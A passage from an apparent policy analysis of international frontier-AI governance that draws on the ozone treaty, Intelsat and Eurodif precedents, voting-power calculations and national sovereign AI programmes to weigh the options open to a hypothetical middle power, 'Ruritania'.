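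Article 10 of the Paris Agreement of 2015 added a "long-term vision" of technology development and transfer, a framework to guide the Technology Mechanism, and a promise of support, including financial support. It set no amount or deadline and placed no duty on patent owners. UNCTAD observes that most treaty provisions on technology transfer are "best efforts" commitments of this sort. Governments had avoided the subject of patents for years. *Facilitating Tech Transfer*, by the Indian research institute TERI, notes that neither the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 nor the text agreed at Cancún mentioned intellectual property.

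Clean technology has spread anyway, mainly through trade. In December 2026 the UN's climate chief reported that renewables made up more than 85% of the generating capacity added worldwide in the previous year (Stiell 2026, *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*). More than 90% of new renewable projects produced electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels. A country that buys solar panels can use them for decades without learning to make them, so cheap imports have met much of the need with little transfer of know-how. Perrone (2022, *Technology Transfer and Climate Change*) doubts that a private, market-led approach will be enough and argues, from developing countries' point of view, that governments need to do more.

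| | Ozone treaty | Climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "Every practicable step" to ensure transfer on fair terms | "All practicable steps" to promote and finance it, "as appropriate" |
| Duty of developing countries | End the use of listed chemicals by fixed dates | Under the Paris Agreement, submit national targets that they choose themselves |
| Main body for technology | A fund that has paid out 3.9 billion dollars | A centre with roughly 10 million dollars a year |
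| Penalty for staying out | Trade bans | None |
| Result | Near-complete phase-out, but slow transfer of manufacturing | Wide use of cheap equipment, mostly through ordinary trade |

### Why the results differed

The ozone treaty dealt with a short list of chemicals, each with a limited number of uses and manufacturers. Members could write the list into an annex, count the tonnes and work out what each factory needed, which helps explain why the phase-out was manageable. The climate treaties cover power stations, steel, transport and farming, so nobody could draw up a comparable list. The small number of manufacturers under the ozone treaty also made licensing harder and helps explain why know-how was expensive. India, for example, had almost no choice of seller for HFC-134a technology.

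Cost probably mattered more. When members created the Fund in 1990, they stated in the treaty that the money needed was "predictable" in amount and could make a substantial difference. Britain offered at least 9 million dollars for the first three years. Replacing the world's energy system costs trillions, and no donor can offer to pay everyone's incremental costs. The difference in cost explains why the climate treaties have no equivalent of the Fund, but not why companies refused reasonable terms under the ozone treaty, where the sums were small.

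Patents do not explain the difference between the treaties very well, because companies in rich countries held important patents in both fields. They explain more about the differences between industries under the ozone treaty. Indian makers of sprays and foams switched quickly to unpatented substitutes, while makers of refrigerants and fire extinguishers struggled. Price may also have contributed, since the unpatented substitutes were often cheaper than CFCs. Patents did not stop the phase-out, because a country that couldn't make a substitute could usually import it.

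Donors gained from helping with ozone, since CFCs released in India damage the ozone layer above Europe too. At the 1990 meeting, the British speaker argued that the controls could succeed only if all countries joined, including poor ones, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The donors' companies gained as well. Down To Earth's *The gas game* quotes an account that large chemical firms such as DuPont and ICI were already well placed to sell the alternatives. But a shared interest cannot by itself explain why one promise worked better than the other, because a cut in carbon emissions also benefits everyone, wherever it happens. The shared interest in ozone gave donors a reason to want India to use substitutes, whether or not India made them. Local production could speed up the switch by lowering prices, but it took sales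 away from the donors' own companies.

The trade bans gave outsiders a strong reason to join. Thailand imported all its CFCs and would have lost its main suppliers if it had stayed out, and the treaty's controls affected about 42% of South Korea's electronics exports. India, which mostly supplied itself, joined mainly because it expected money and technology. The bans threatened the trade of countries that kept using CFCs outside the treaty, but there was no penalty for companies that refused to sell a licence. This difference in enforcement helps explain why the phase-out succeeded and why the record on transferring know-how was disappointing.

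Three factors together explain the phase-out better than any one alone: the cost was modest and predictable, the list of chemicals was short, and states that stayed out of the treaty faced a penalty. Manufacturing ability spread later, when patents expired and competition increased.

### What a promise of AI know-how could borrow

An AI project that asked other states not to train frontier models could copy some of these arrangements. It could list the costs of complying, such as retraining engineers or adapting public services to shared models, and pay them from a fund run jointly by donors and recipients. It could also copy the clause that links compliance to help, so that a state could formally challenge its own obligations if the promised help did not arrive.

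Such a clause gives a country leverage only if others need its cooperation. When India and China were deciding whether to join the ozone treaty, donors agreed to add 80 million dollars to a Fund that had started with 160 million. They did so because two countries that large could have undone everyone else's cuts. A large state with its own chips and AI companies would have similar bargaining power over a project. Ruritania could not train a frontier model, so promising not to would give it little leverage unless it acted with other states.

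A government-run project could also promise more than governments could in 1990, because it would own its know-how. It could not blame a private company for refusing to share. But it might fear creating a competitor, as DuPont did, and it would have more reason to if it wanted to remain the only frontier developer.

Frontier AI differs most from the ozone substitutes in what people can do with the knowledge. The ozone treaty's trade rules discourage members from giving non-members technology for making the harmful chemicals but exempt technology for replacing or destroying them, and chemists can tell the two kinds apart. But a method for training a very capable medical model may work just as well for a model that attacks computer networks, and an engineer who learns it can take it to another employer or country.

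HFC-134a and related substitutes spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 members agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut them too. World production and use of these gases peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Governments could correct the mistake of adopting them by gradually lowering each country's limits on the gases. Because governments could not reduce what engineers know about training AI, they would have to control chips or the engineers' work instead.

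Some AI know-how is much safer to share. The project could teach Ruritanians to run servers, adapt a model to their language, test it for faults and protect a data centre from thieves. These skills would help Ruritania switch to another model faster and would add little to what a dangerous group could do. Ruritania would then be like Thailand, able to use the technology well but not to make it, which would not satisfy a state with India's ambitions.

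Makers of HFC-134a benefited from the passage of time, but such a state could not count on doing so, because a monopoly that published nothing might keep its training methods secret indefinitely. The project could imitate a patent by agreeing to publish each method after a fixed number of years. But it could reasonably publish only methods that were no longer dangerous by then, and it might never be sure which those were, because more computing power can make an old method more capable.

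The exemption for outsiders who obey the rules would be easier to adopt. Under the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, a country that refused to join the international laboratory would lose its supply of chips. If the project followed the ozone treaty instead, Ruritania could stay out, accept inspections to show it was not training frontier models, and keep buying chips for its hospitals.

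## Sharing votes, vetoes and ownership

If Ruritania stayed outside the project and accepted inspections, other countries would still decide whether it had passed them and how many chips it could buy. Decision rights would give it some influence over these choices. Such rights can make a country's access to AI and compute more secure, though they don't provide either.

In the first cutoff example, Ruritania stood to lose 41. If the chance of a cutoff is 10% a year, its expected loss is 4.1 a year. If a say in the project's decisions reduces the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to 0.82. But having a say doesn't improve Ruritania's fallback, so it still loses 41 if the project cuts it off anyway.

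### Six kinds of influence

Politicians use "a say" for rights of very different strength.

| Right | What Ruritania could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Read the project's safety tests and plans | Change them |
| Consultation | Object before the project decides | Prevent the decision |
| Vote | Help one side win | Change the result, unless the other votes are close |
| Veto | Stop a decision that needs its consent | Make the project do something new |
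| Physical control | Switch off machines on its soil, or withhold part of a key | Run the model alone |
| Shares without votes | Collect part of the profits | Influence how the project earns them |

A veto can protect only what a country already has. If the project needed Ruritania's consent to close Ruritania's accounts, Ruritania could keep its access, but it couldn't make the project study an infection that occurs only there. A veto also works only if the people running the machines obey it. If they ignored it, Ruritania would have a legal complaint, whereas a country with physical control of the machines could act without waiting for anyone to obey.

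### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought combines several of these rights in its plan for an international project, "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join as an ordinary member. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty would let them exceed 10^27 calculations only with the project's approval and under oversight.

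Votes would be allocated by ownership share. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what basic rules it follows, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The draft treaty attached to the plan keeps the two-thirds vote but does not require the founders' agreement.

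The founders would also have some physical control. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

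Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's secret sharing for this. In the simplest case, someone draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at a secret number, and gives each of two people one point on the line. The two points together fix the line and reveal the number, but either point alone is compatible with any number. If nine founders each held a point on a more complicated curve, which takes six points to fix, any six of them could reveal the number but five could not.

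With equal shares, however, any six founders could decrypt the model, even if the United States were not among them. Those six could never win a vote without the United States, so American negotiators would probably insist that every decryption also require an American share.

### How much power a vote carries

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote would decide the outcome. It considers every group of members that could vote yes. A member is critical to a group if the group wins with it and loses without it. The member's index is the number of groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

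Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs more than 50. The winning groups are the first and second members, the first and third, and all three. The first member is critical three times and the others once each. Their indices are therefore 60%, 20% and 20%, which means the member with 1 vote has as much power as the member with 49.

The table assumes that the United States has 52% of the votes, the eight other founders have 1.875% each, and Ruritania and ten other non-founding countries have 3% each. Under a simple majority, the United States can win every vote alone, so no other country has any voting power. Ruritania could buy a tenth of the project and still never change a result. Under the two-thirds rule, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points (66.7 − 52).

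| Rule | United States | Each other founder | Each non-founding country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds of votes | 66% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | 25% | 9.3% | 0.1% |

The founders' rule greatly strengthens America's allies. Any four founders can block a major decision, even with only 7.5% of the votes between them. But the rule takes power from Ruritania as well as from the United States. Once the United States has persuaded five other founders, it has 61.4% of the votes and needs only two of the eleven remaining countries, so it can usually do without Ruritania.

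The index treats every combination of countries as equally likely, although allies tend to vote together. It also understates American power. The other members together have 48% of the votes, so no major decision could pass without the United States, and no other member has such a veto.

Non-voting shares could let the United States meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership, so non-members' shares, which are 10% of the total, would apparently carry no votes. If companies bought another 12% in non-voting shares, and the project counted only voting shares, 78% of the equity would count. Two-thirds of that is 52% of the total, which is the American stake. Only the founders' rule, which the draft omits, would then restrain the United States. Forethought intends the American share of votes to be 52%, but the plan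 doesn't explain who would cast the votes that the non-voting shares lack.

### Profits without votes

As a non-member in good standing, Ruritania would receive dividends from the 10% of profit set aside for such countries. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among them, and half in proportion to population. With 190 countries and eight billion people, Ruritania's share would be about 0.026% + 0.019% = 0.045%. On a profit of 3 trillion dollars, it would get about 1.35 billion dollars, or 45 dollars a person. That is close to the 50 dollars in the Windfall Clause example, and payments would start with the first dollar of profit.

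The members would decide whether Ruritania was still in good standing, and Ruritania would have no vote on this. If they decided it was not, Ruritania would lose its dividends as well as its access and trade.

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) summarises a different plan, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a host government, most likely the American one, and investors everywhere, including foreign governments, could buy shares. Bostrom expects well-tested property law to be more robust than a newly designed institution. The plan would also be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, and AI companies would have less reason to resist it.

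Such a company could separate profits from votes. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, carrying one, ten and a thousand votes per share. Anyone might buy the first class, while only people from countries that accepted common AI rules could buy the others. If the company issued 900, 90 and 10 shares of the three classes, and each share earned the same dividend, there would be 900 + 900 + 10,000 = 11,800 votes. Owners of the first class would receive 90% of the profits but have under 8% of the votes, while owners of the third would receive 1% of the profits and have 85% of the votes.

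Non-voting shares would let a cautious host take foreign money without giving up control. Ruritania might accept them as an investment, but they wouldn't protect its hospitals. Even voting shares would have limits, since foreign owners of Anthropic could not have overruled the Commerce Department in June.

Critics doubt that any government could credibly promise not to seize a company this important. Bostrom replies that this objection concerns the plan's chances rather than its merits, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the United States to keep its financial commitments. But the higher borrowing costs that deter a government from defaulting might not deter it from seizing the only frontier AI, because it could gain far more than it lost.

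### How votes changed at Intelsat

The original Intelsat is the best precedent for sharing control of a new technology that one country dominates. The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the 1960s. It chose a joint one mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. In 1964 it formed Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

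Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat based countries' votes on their use of the system, which negotiators first estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. This helps dependent countries, because their influence grows as they rely more on the service. The AI plan bases votes on investment instead, so a country that ran its hospitals on the project's models but couldn't afford shares would get no votes.

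The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave the American member 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% between them, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. New members could therefore reduce the American share to no lower than 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

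Fourteen kinds of decision needed a total vote at least 12.5 points above that of the largest member, the United States. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days about certain budgets, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

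The United States had promised to renegotiate as part of the bargain, and new rules took effect in 1973. JAXA's *Article IX* limits any one governor to 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three allies to block them. By 1996, the American company's investment share had fallen to 19%, still the largest, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

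Votes in Intelsat did not give members control of the rockets. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts in the shared system without paying royalties, but the treaty excluded launch technology. From 1965, American policy prohibited US launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. France and Germany built their own Symphonie satellites, but had no rocket to launch them after a European programme failed. According to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, the United States launched them but restricted their commercial use. Europe's first launcher, Ariane, flew in 1979.

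Intelsat shows that a dominant country can agree to limits and later accept tighter ones, even while it controls something everyone needs. Like Intelsat, the AI plan would begin with temporary rules, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But both sides in Intelsat expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI were growing.

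### Iran's share in a French uranium plant

Nuclear power stations generally run on enriched uranium, and enriching it further produces material for bombs. In 1973 Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain founded Eurodif to enrich uranium at a plant in France. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes how the partners would finance the plant and receive the enriched uranium, while only France had access to the technology.

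In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission 1 billion dollars, which would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output. Iran paid another 180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new government initially had no interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. The plant began operating that year. Iran wanted its loan back and France wanted payment for the cancelled orders. They settled only at the end of 1991, when Iran received 1.6 billion dollars including interest.

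By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cited French press reports that Iran's foreign minister had asked for it at the last moment, just after France announced it would sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France refused to deliver, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

Iran remained an owner, with an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* reports that Iran held 40% of the company Sofidif, which held 25% of Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 settlement this stake gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. It did bring dividends, until France blocked them in 2007 under United Nations sanctions. In Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009), a spokeswoman for Areva,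 the French company that owned the rest, confirmed that Iran had never received any enriched uranium from France.

Iran cancelled first, which weakens the case as evidence of a host's bad faith, but it is still good evidence that shares alone don't secure supply. Iran's claim to the uranium came from a contract, and when France treated the contract as expired, owning a tenth of the plant made no difference. To protect its access to AI, Ruritania would need a right to use the models that is separate from its shares and would survive a change of government.

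### Whether votes can bind the host

Eurodif operated under French law, and its machines were in France. An AI project in one country would have the same weakness, because the host could ignore a vote it lost. Under Forethought's draft, the other members could not outvote the United States to punish it for breaking the treaty. Enforcement is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, and the other members together have 48%.

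Forethought's answer is physical control. If half of the machines were in allied countries, an American government that seized the project would get only the other half. The switches are meant to put that half at risk too, though they carry the same dangers here as in any other setting. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject them, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The American chips would then be safe, and the allies could deny the United States only the chips they owned themselves.

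Dividing the encrypted weights protects a model best when nobody is using it, because machines the host controls must decrypt the weights to run it. The allies' votes would therefore restrain the United States mainly while it still wanted their money, researchers and chip-making equipment.

### Vetoes and deadlock

Giving more countries a veto would restrain the host further, but could leave the project unable to decide anything. GAO reports that in the 1990s decision-makers at Intelsat began to think its intergovernmental structure made it too slow for a changing market. Its members privatised it by 2001, although competition and the end of the Cold War also contributed. A frontier AI project might have to respond to a dangerous discovery within days.

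Supporters can reply that early Intelsat, which used special majorities too, launched its first satellite within a year and had global coverage within five years. The AI plan also leaves most decisions to a simple majority, which the United States holds alone. The project stays fast because the other members have no power over daily business.

The harm a deadlock does depends on what happens while it lasts. If four founders block the deployment of a new model, the project keeps using the old one, which is usually safe. If they block action against a member that is secretly training a dangerous model, the training continues. A project could therefore require broad agreement to deploy a model but let a few members pause one. It could also copy Intelsat's 60-day rule, which lowered the number of votes needed when a dispute ran long.

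Ruritania would worry if pauses were easy to trigger, because a few members could then interrupt its hospitals' supply. It might ask for a rule that a pause ends after a fixed period unless a larger majority renews it.

### The countries still outside

The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought admits that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. It sees one country deciding everything as the realistic alternative. The United States likewise kept developing countries out of the first Intelsat negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country.

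The reply is plausible about a project's founding but less so about what comes later. Intelsat's 1973 rules gave each country one vote in an assembly, although investors and governors kept their own bodies with weighted voting. Five or more small members from the same region could also claim a joint seat on the board, however little they had invested. There could be up to five such seats, and Ruritania could have shared one with four neighbours. The ozone treaty's fund went further by requiring separate majorities of recipients and donors.

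An AI project could copy either rule for decisions that mainly affect recipients, such as whether to cut off a country's access. The United States would give up less this way than if it also shared control over training and deployment. But a seat is useful to Ruritania only if it can afford staff who understand the decisions being voted on.

### Votes and the spread of dangerous capability

Sharing votes doesn't directly spread capability, because a vote doesn't let anyone run a model, but it does require sharing sensitive information. A governor deciding whether to deploy a model has to see what it can do, including its most dangerous test results. Each government that receives these reports adds officials who might leak them and computers that spies might break into.

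The project could limit the risk by showing governors what a model can do but not how its developers trained it. Eurodif used a stricter version of this approach, and Arms Control Today credits it with minimising the risk of partners diverting technology or nuclear material. But the secrecy also denied partners information they needed to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new technology. Urenco, a rival enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up by treaty, avoided this inequality between partners. If Ruritania's governor received only summaries written by the project's staff, its vote would be little more than consultation.

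Voters can also choose to spread capability, since they decide when to release weights. Requiring more countries to agree makes a release less likely, so the founders' rule helps keep weights secret. But capability could still spread if the United States offered some members copies of a model in return for their votes on something else.

Giving other states a say may also reduce their wish to build frontier AI themselves, but only if they trust that it will be honoured. Iran treats France's refusal to deliver as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable, and argues that it should therefore produce all its nuclear fuel at home. An AI project that sold voting shares to a capable state and then ignored its votes could give that state a similar argument for training its own models.

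## What states' own AI programmes show about what they want

Many governments already back efforts to own or control AI models, chips or data at home. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts 184 of these sovereign AI programmes across 67 countries in mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. If these governments want control for its own sake, a monopoly project could not satisfy them with cheap access to its models.

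### The argument from what states pay for

Economists often infer what people want from what they buy when they could have bought something else, an approach called revealed preference. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. States could buy cheap access to better models than they can build.
2. They pay to build their own models instead.
3. Building brings them little except control.
4. They therefore value control above access.

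Buying access costs far less than developing a competitive model. In the earlier estimate, sending all of Ruritania's questions to GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about 290 million dollars a year. But a subscription can be cut off, as happened in June 2026, when foreign customers lost Claude Fable 5 at a few hours' notice. A state that builds a model may simply want access that nobody can take away.

States also rarely build AI instead of buying it. South Korean organisations were among those that received Claude Mythos Preview while their government was paying for Korean models. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classes 59% of programmes as infrastructure, such as data centres, and 32% as model projects. Only 21 projects train a model from scratch. Of the 25 that name the existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's open-weight Llama. Adapting Llama costs a fraction of what training a model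 does and gives a government a model that Meta can't withdraw, so choosing it shows only that the government will pay a little for control.

The third premise, that building brings little except control, is harder to judge without looking at particular programmes.

### Five programmes

South Korea launched a contest for a national model in June 2025. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the goal is at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The government chose five teams and has been eliminating them in rounds. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain. Officials raised their support from around 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000 in the second half of 2026.

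SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion weights. The company trained it from scratch in about 73 days, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips it obtained itself, and published the weights. The model's successor has 688 billion, according to 안 and 서 (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24.

By autumn the government had concluded that the contest was too small. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a second programme, meant to produce a national model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won (3.48 billion dollars) in return for equity, and companies would have to match the investment. The state would spend 3.9 trillion won of its share on 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and the rest on training data. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the president proposed another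 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in 2027. The state's investment in the national model would be less than a fifth of the combined total, and only about 0.6% of the 825-trillion-won national budget (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026).

India has 11 AI programmes, more than any other country, and is one of the few places with working projects in chips, models and data. In 2024 its government approved about $1.2 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises chip time. Two model projects, Sarvam and Param2, presented results at a summit in Delhi in February 2026.

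Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch at its public universities and national supercomputing centre. The largest version has 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

The United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed. Abu Dhabi's state research institute has published its own Falcon models since 2023, but the Emirates' money has also gone into foreign systems. The American company Oracle operates a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

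France relies on Mistral, a private company that Chatham House says has substantial backing from the French government. In late October 2026, Mistral published the trillion weights of its Large 4 model. Stored at one byte per weight, the model would fit on five of the chips in the earlier memory table, so Ruritania could run it without having paid towards its development. Mistral's models already tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common base for other countries' national models.

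| Country | What it controls | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Training, weights and the companies involved | Nvidia chips |
| India | Its own models, datasets and data centres | Chips |
| Switzerland | Training, weights and the supercomputer | Nvidia chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Where government data is stored, and the Falcon models | Nvidia chips, Oracle's cloud and, for at least one model, a base from China's Alibaba |
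| France | A leading company under French law, with published weights | Chips |

All five still rely on American-designed chips. CNAS found Nvidia chips in 45% of all infrastructure projects, and *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein 2026) gives a much higher figure for national language models. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. That is correct but understates the benefit of the shift, because chips that a country owns keep working after a cutoff.

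### What else the money might buy

Governments have at least five reasons to pay for a national model besides a general taste for control, and each predicts slightly different behaviour.

Most state AI programmes adapt a downloadable model, as would be expected if states mainly wanted AI in their own language. That motive doesn't explain why Korea and Switzerland trained models from scratch.

*Data protection* requires a model that runs on trusted machines, but the state doesn't need its own model. Ticino's translator and Abu Dhabi's cloud both fit this motive. Abu Dhabi's stated aims include keeping sensitive data inside the emirate, and a government more worried about being cut off than about protecting its data would be unlikely to have let an American company run the machines.

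The best evidence for *industrial policy* comes from the Korean contest. One entrant, Motif, had built a model that ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any from outside the United States and China. The government eliminated Motif in August because the judges gave benchmark scores only 40 points out of 100 and rated Motif lower on practical usefulness (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Korean officials wanted models that Korean companies would use and build businesses on. If they had only wanted the strongest possible fallback, they would probably have kept Motif.

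*Prestige* is hard to isolate as a motive. The vice-minister in charge said the results strengthened Korea's position as one of the world's three leading AI powers, but a minister would say that whatever the reason for the programme.

The last motive is *insurance against a cutoff*. Governments feared losing foreign suppliers before the American order of June 2026, and CNAS attributes the rise in models trained from scratch to that fear. The number of such models has roughly doubled every year. The boom in new AI programmes also came before the order, so the order did not cause it. CNAS counted 51 new programmes in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, a slight slowdown. Britain announced a 1.1-billion-pound plan for computing and chips on 8 June, four days before the order, and the European Union had proposed its own package a few days earlier.

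What leaders said and did that June is more revealing. Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who said the loss of the two Claude models resulted from relying too heavily on particular models and argued for diversification. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, lobbied Washington to restore access, and his AI adviser tried to get Britain onto a future list of approved countries. Britain probably wouldn't have started by asking for access back if it had valued control more. Both governments seem to have wanted a frontier model and something to use if they lost it.

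Korea's larger programme followed the cutoff, but the officials involved trace it to April, when Anthropic previewed Mythos, and cite national security and threats to computer networks. We can't tell from the timing whether Korea was more worried about what the model could do or about losing access to it. Either worry would give a government reason to want a strong model of its own.

The evidence suggests that states will pay modest sums for some control as well as access, often because they want to keep that access. Very few have paid what it would cost to do without foreign models, so the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the revealed-preference argument draws.

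### When a state that wants only access should build

In an earlier example, Ruritania lost 89 when a monopoly project withdrew all its models, because Ruritania's fallback was worth only 3 a month. If a national model were worth 6 a month, the loss would be (10 − 6) × 12 + 5 = 53, or 36 less. If the national programme costs 3 a year, it is worth funding when the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 3 ÷ 36, or about 8%, even if Ruritania places no value on control for its own sake.

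The calculation changes if Ruritania can download a model worth 6.5, because a national model worth 6 then adds nothing. The same is true of most national models today, which CNAS places far behind the frontier. They are good insurance only if a state might lose the downloadable models too, or if its government doesn't trust the Chinese developers who make the best ones. Losing the downloadable models would be a much more realistic danger under a monopoly.

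### What a real attempt at the frontier would cost

In the week of the June cutoff, Leicht estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that an independent frontier developer, built as a joint project of allied democracies, would cost roughly 500 billion dollars over four years.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 3 million recent Nvidia chips in reasonably secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to win over voters, industries and host regions | 80 |
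| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for programming, during the first 18 months | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht warns that the chip figures could be off by a lot, but they are consistent with other estimates. At the 45 billion dollars per gigawatt used earlier, his 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost 225 to 270 billion, before the premium he adds for inexperienced builders and scarce chips. Staff are expensive because the project has no promising shares to offer. The 3,000 technical staff would cost about 40 billion dollars, or more than 3 million each per year. Korea's planned 10,000 chips are newer, but Leicht's project would need 300 times as many.

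Getting chips might be harder than raising money. The United States could block chip sales, so the coalition would threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials in return. Leicht hopes this threat would also lead Nvidia, which needs those supplies, to lobby for the coalition in Washington. But he expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first because they rely on the United States for their security. The coalition would then consist of the EU, Canada and Australia, and would lack South Korea's memory chips.

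Leicht rejects cheaper versions, in particular a "fast follower" that stays a few months behind the frontier. A follower can't see what to copy if the United States locks its best models away, and if the models are available, importing them is cheaper than imitating them.

Leicht's argument is too simple, because states may face many situations between full access and none. June's restrictions lasted 19 days and left older models available. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but objects that it risks becoming a case for doing nothing. Leicht grants that followers weaken American leverage a little and are useful for private data. His argument is strongest for armies and intelligence services, which may need whatever their opponents have, and weakest for hospitals. It is also stronger under a monopoly that hides its models.

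Leicht does not recommend starting now either. Before the cutoff, he warned in *Import Imperatives* against concluding that a state must build its own frontier AI to take the technology seriously. Afterwards, he said on 80,000 Hours that he still preferred access deals. He would change his mind if the United States blocked them and governments found the will to pay, but he expects governments won't find it.

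### Build, pool or specialise

Forethought advises middle powers to use their leverage to bargain for access to frontier AI rather than develop it themselves, because catching up with the United States looks too hard. It also recommends heavy use of American models, so that companies would lose more by cutting a country off. But the country would lose more too. In the first cutoff table, heavier use raised Ruritania's loss from 41 to 101.

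Forethought and Leicht's costed project would draw on the same leverage. If Europe threatens to withhold lithography machines so that it can buy chips for its own developer, it can't easily use the same threat to secure access to American models. Leicht recognises this and calls his project an all-in bet.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice between the two. Chatham House likewise thinks the EU can gain some autonomy by pooling its efforts, though not lead at the frontier. It also describes three other paths. States can specialise in something the AI industry needs, as the Netherlands has with ASML. They can align with one great power, as the Emirates did, giving up the hope of full independence in exchange for privileged access. Or they can hedge, like Japan,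 which uses American chips and cloud services but pays for Japanese-language models for its government.

| Strategy | What a state would own | Main weakness if one project held the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Build jointly at the frontier | Part of a rival developer | The project's government could ban the work or withhold chips |
| Bargain for access | Assets the project needs | The project may stop needing them |
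| Pool smaller efforts | Part of a weaker model and shared machines | Members may all need the machines at once |
| Specialise | One important link in the supply chain | Few countries have one, and building one takes decades |
| Align | Favourable terms from the project | No second great power to turn to |
| Hedge | The ability to switch suppliers | No comparable supplier to switch to |

Aligning and hedging lose the most under a monopoly, because both depend on rival suppliers. Winter-Levy says the right choice depends on a country's position and on technical progress, and cites Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors as a bet that paid off. Ruritania has no such industry to build on, so it would do best to join a pool, use other countries' published models, and save its money for engineers and chips.

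### What would persuade states to stop building

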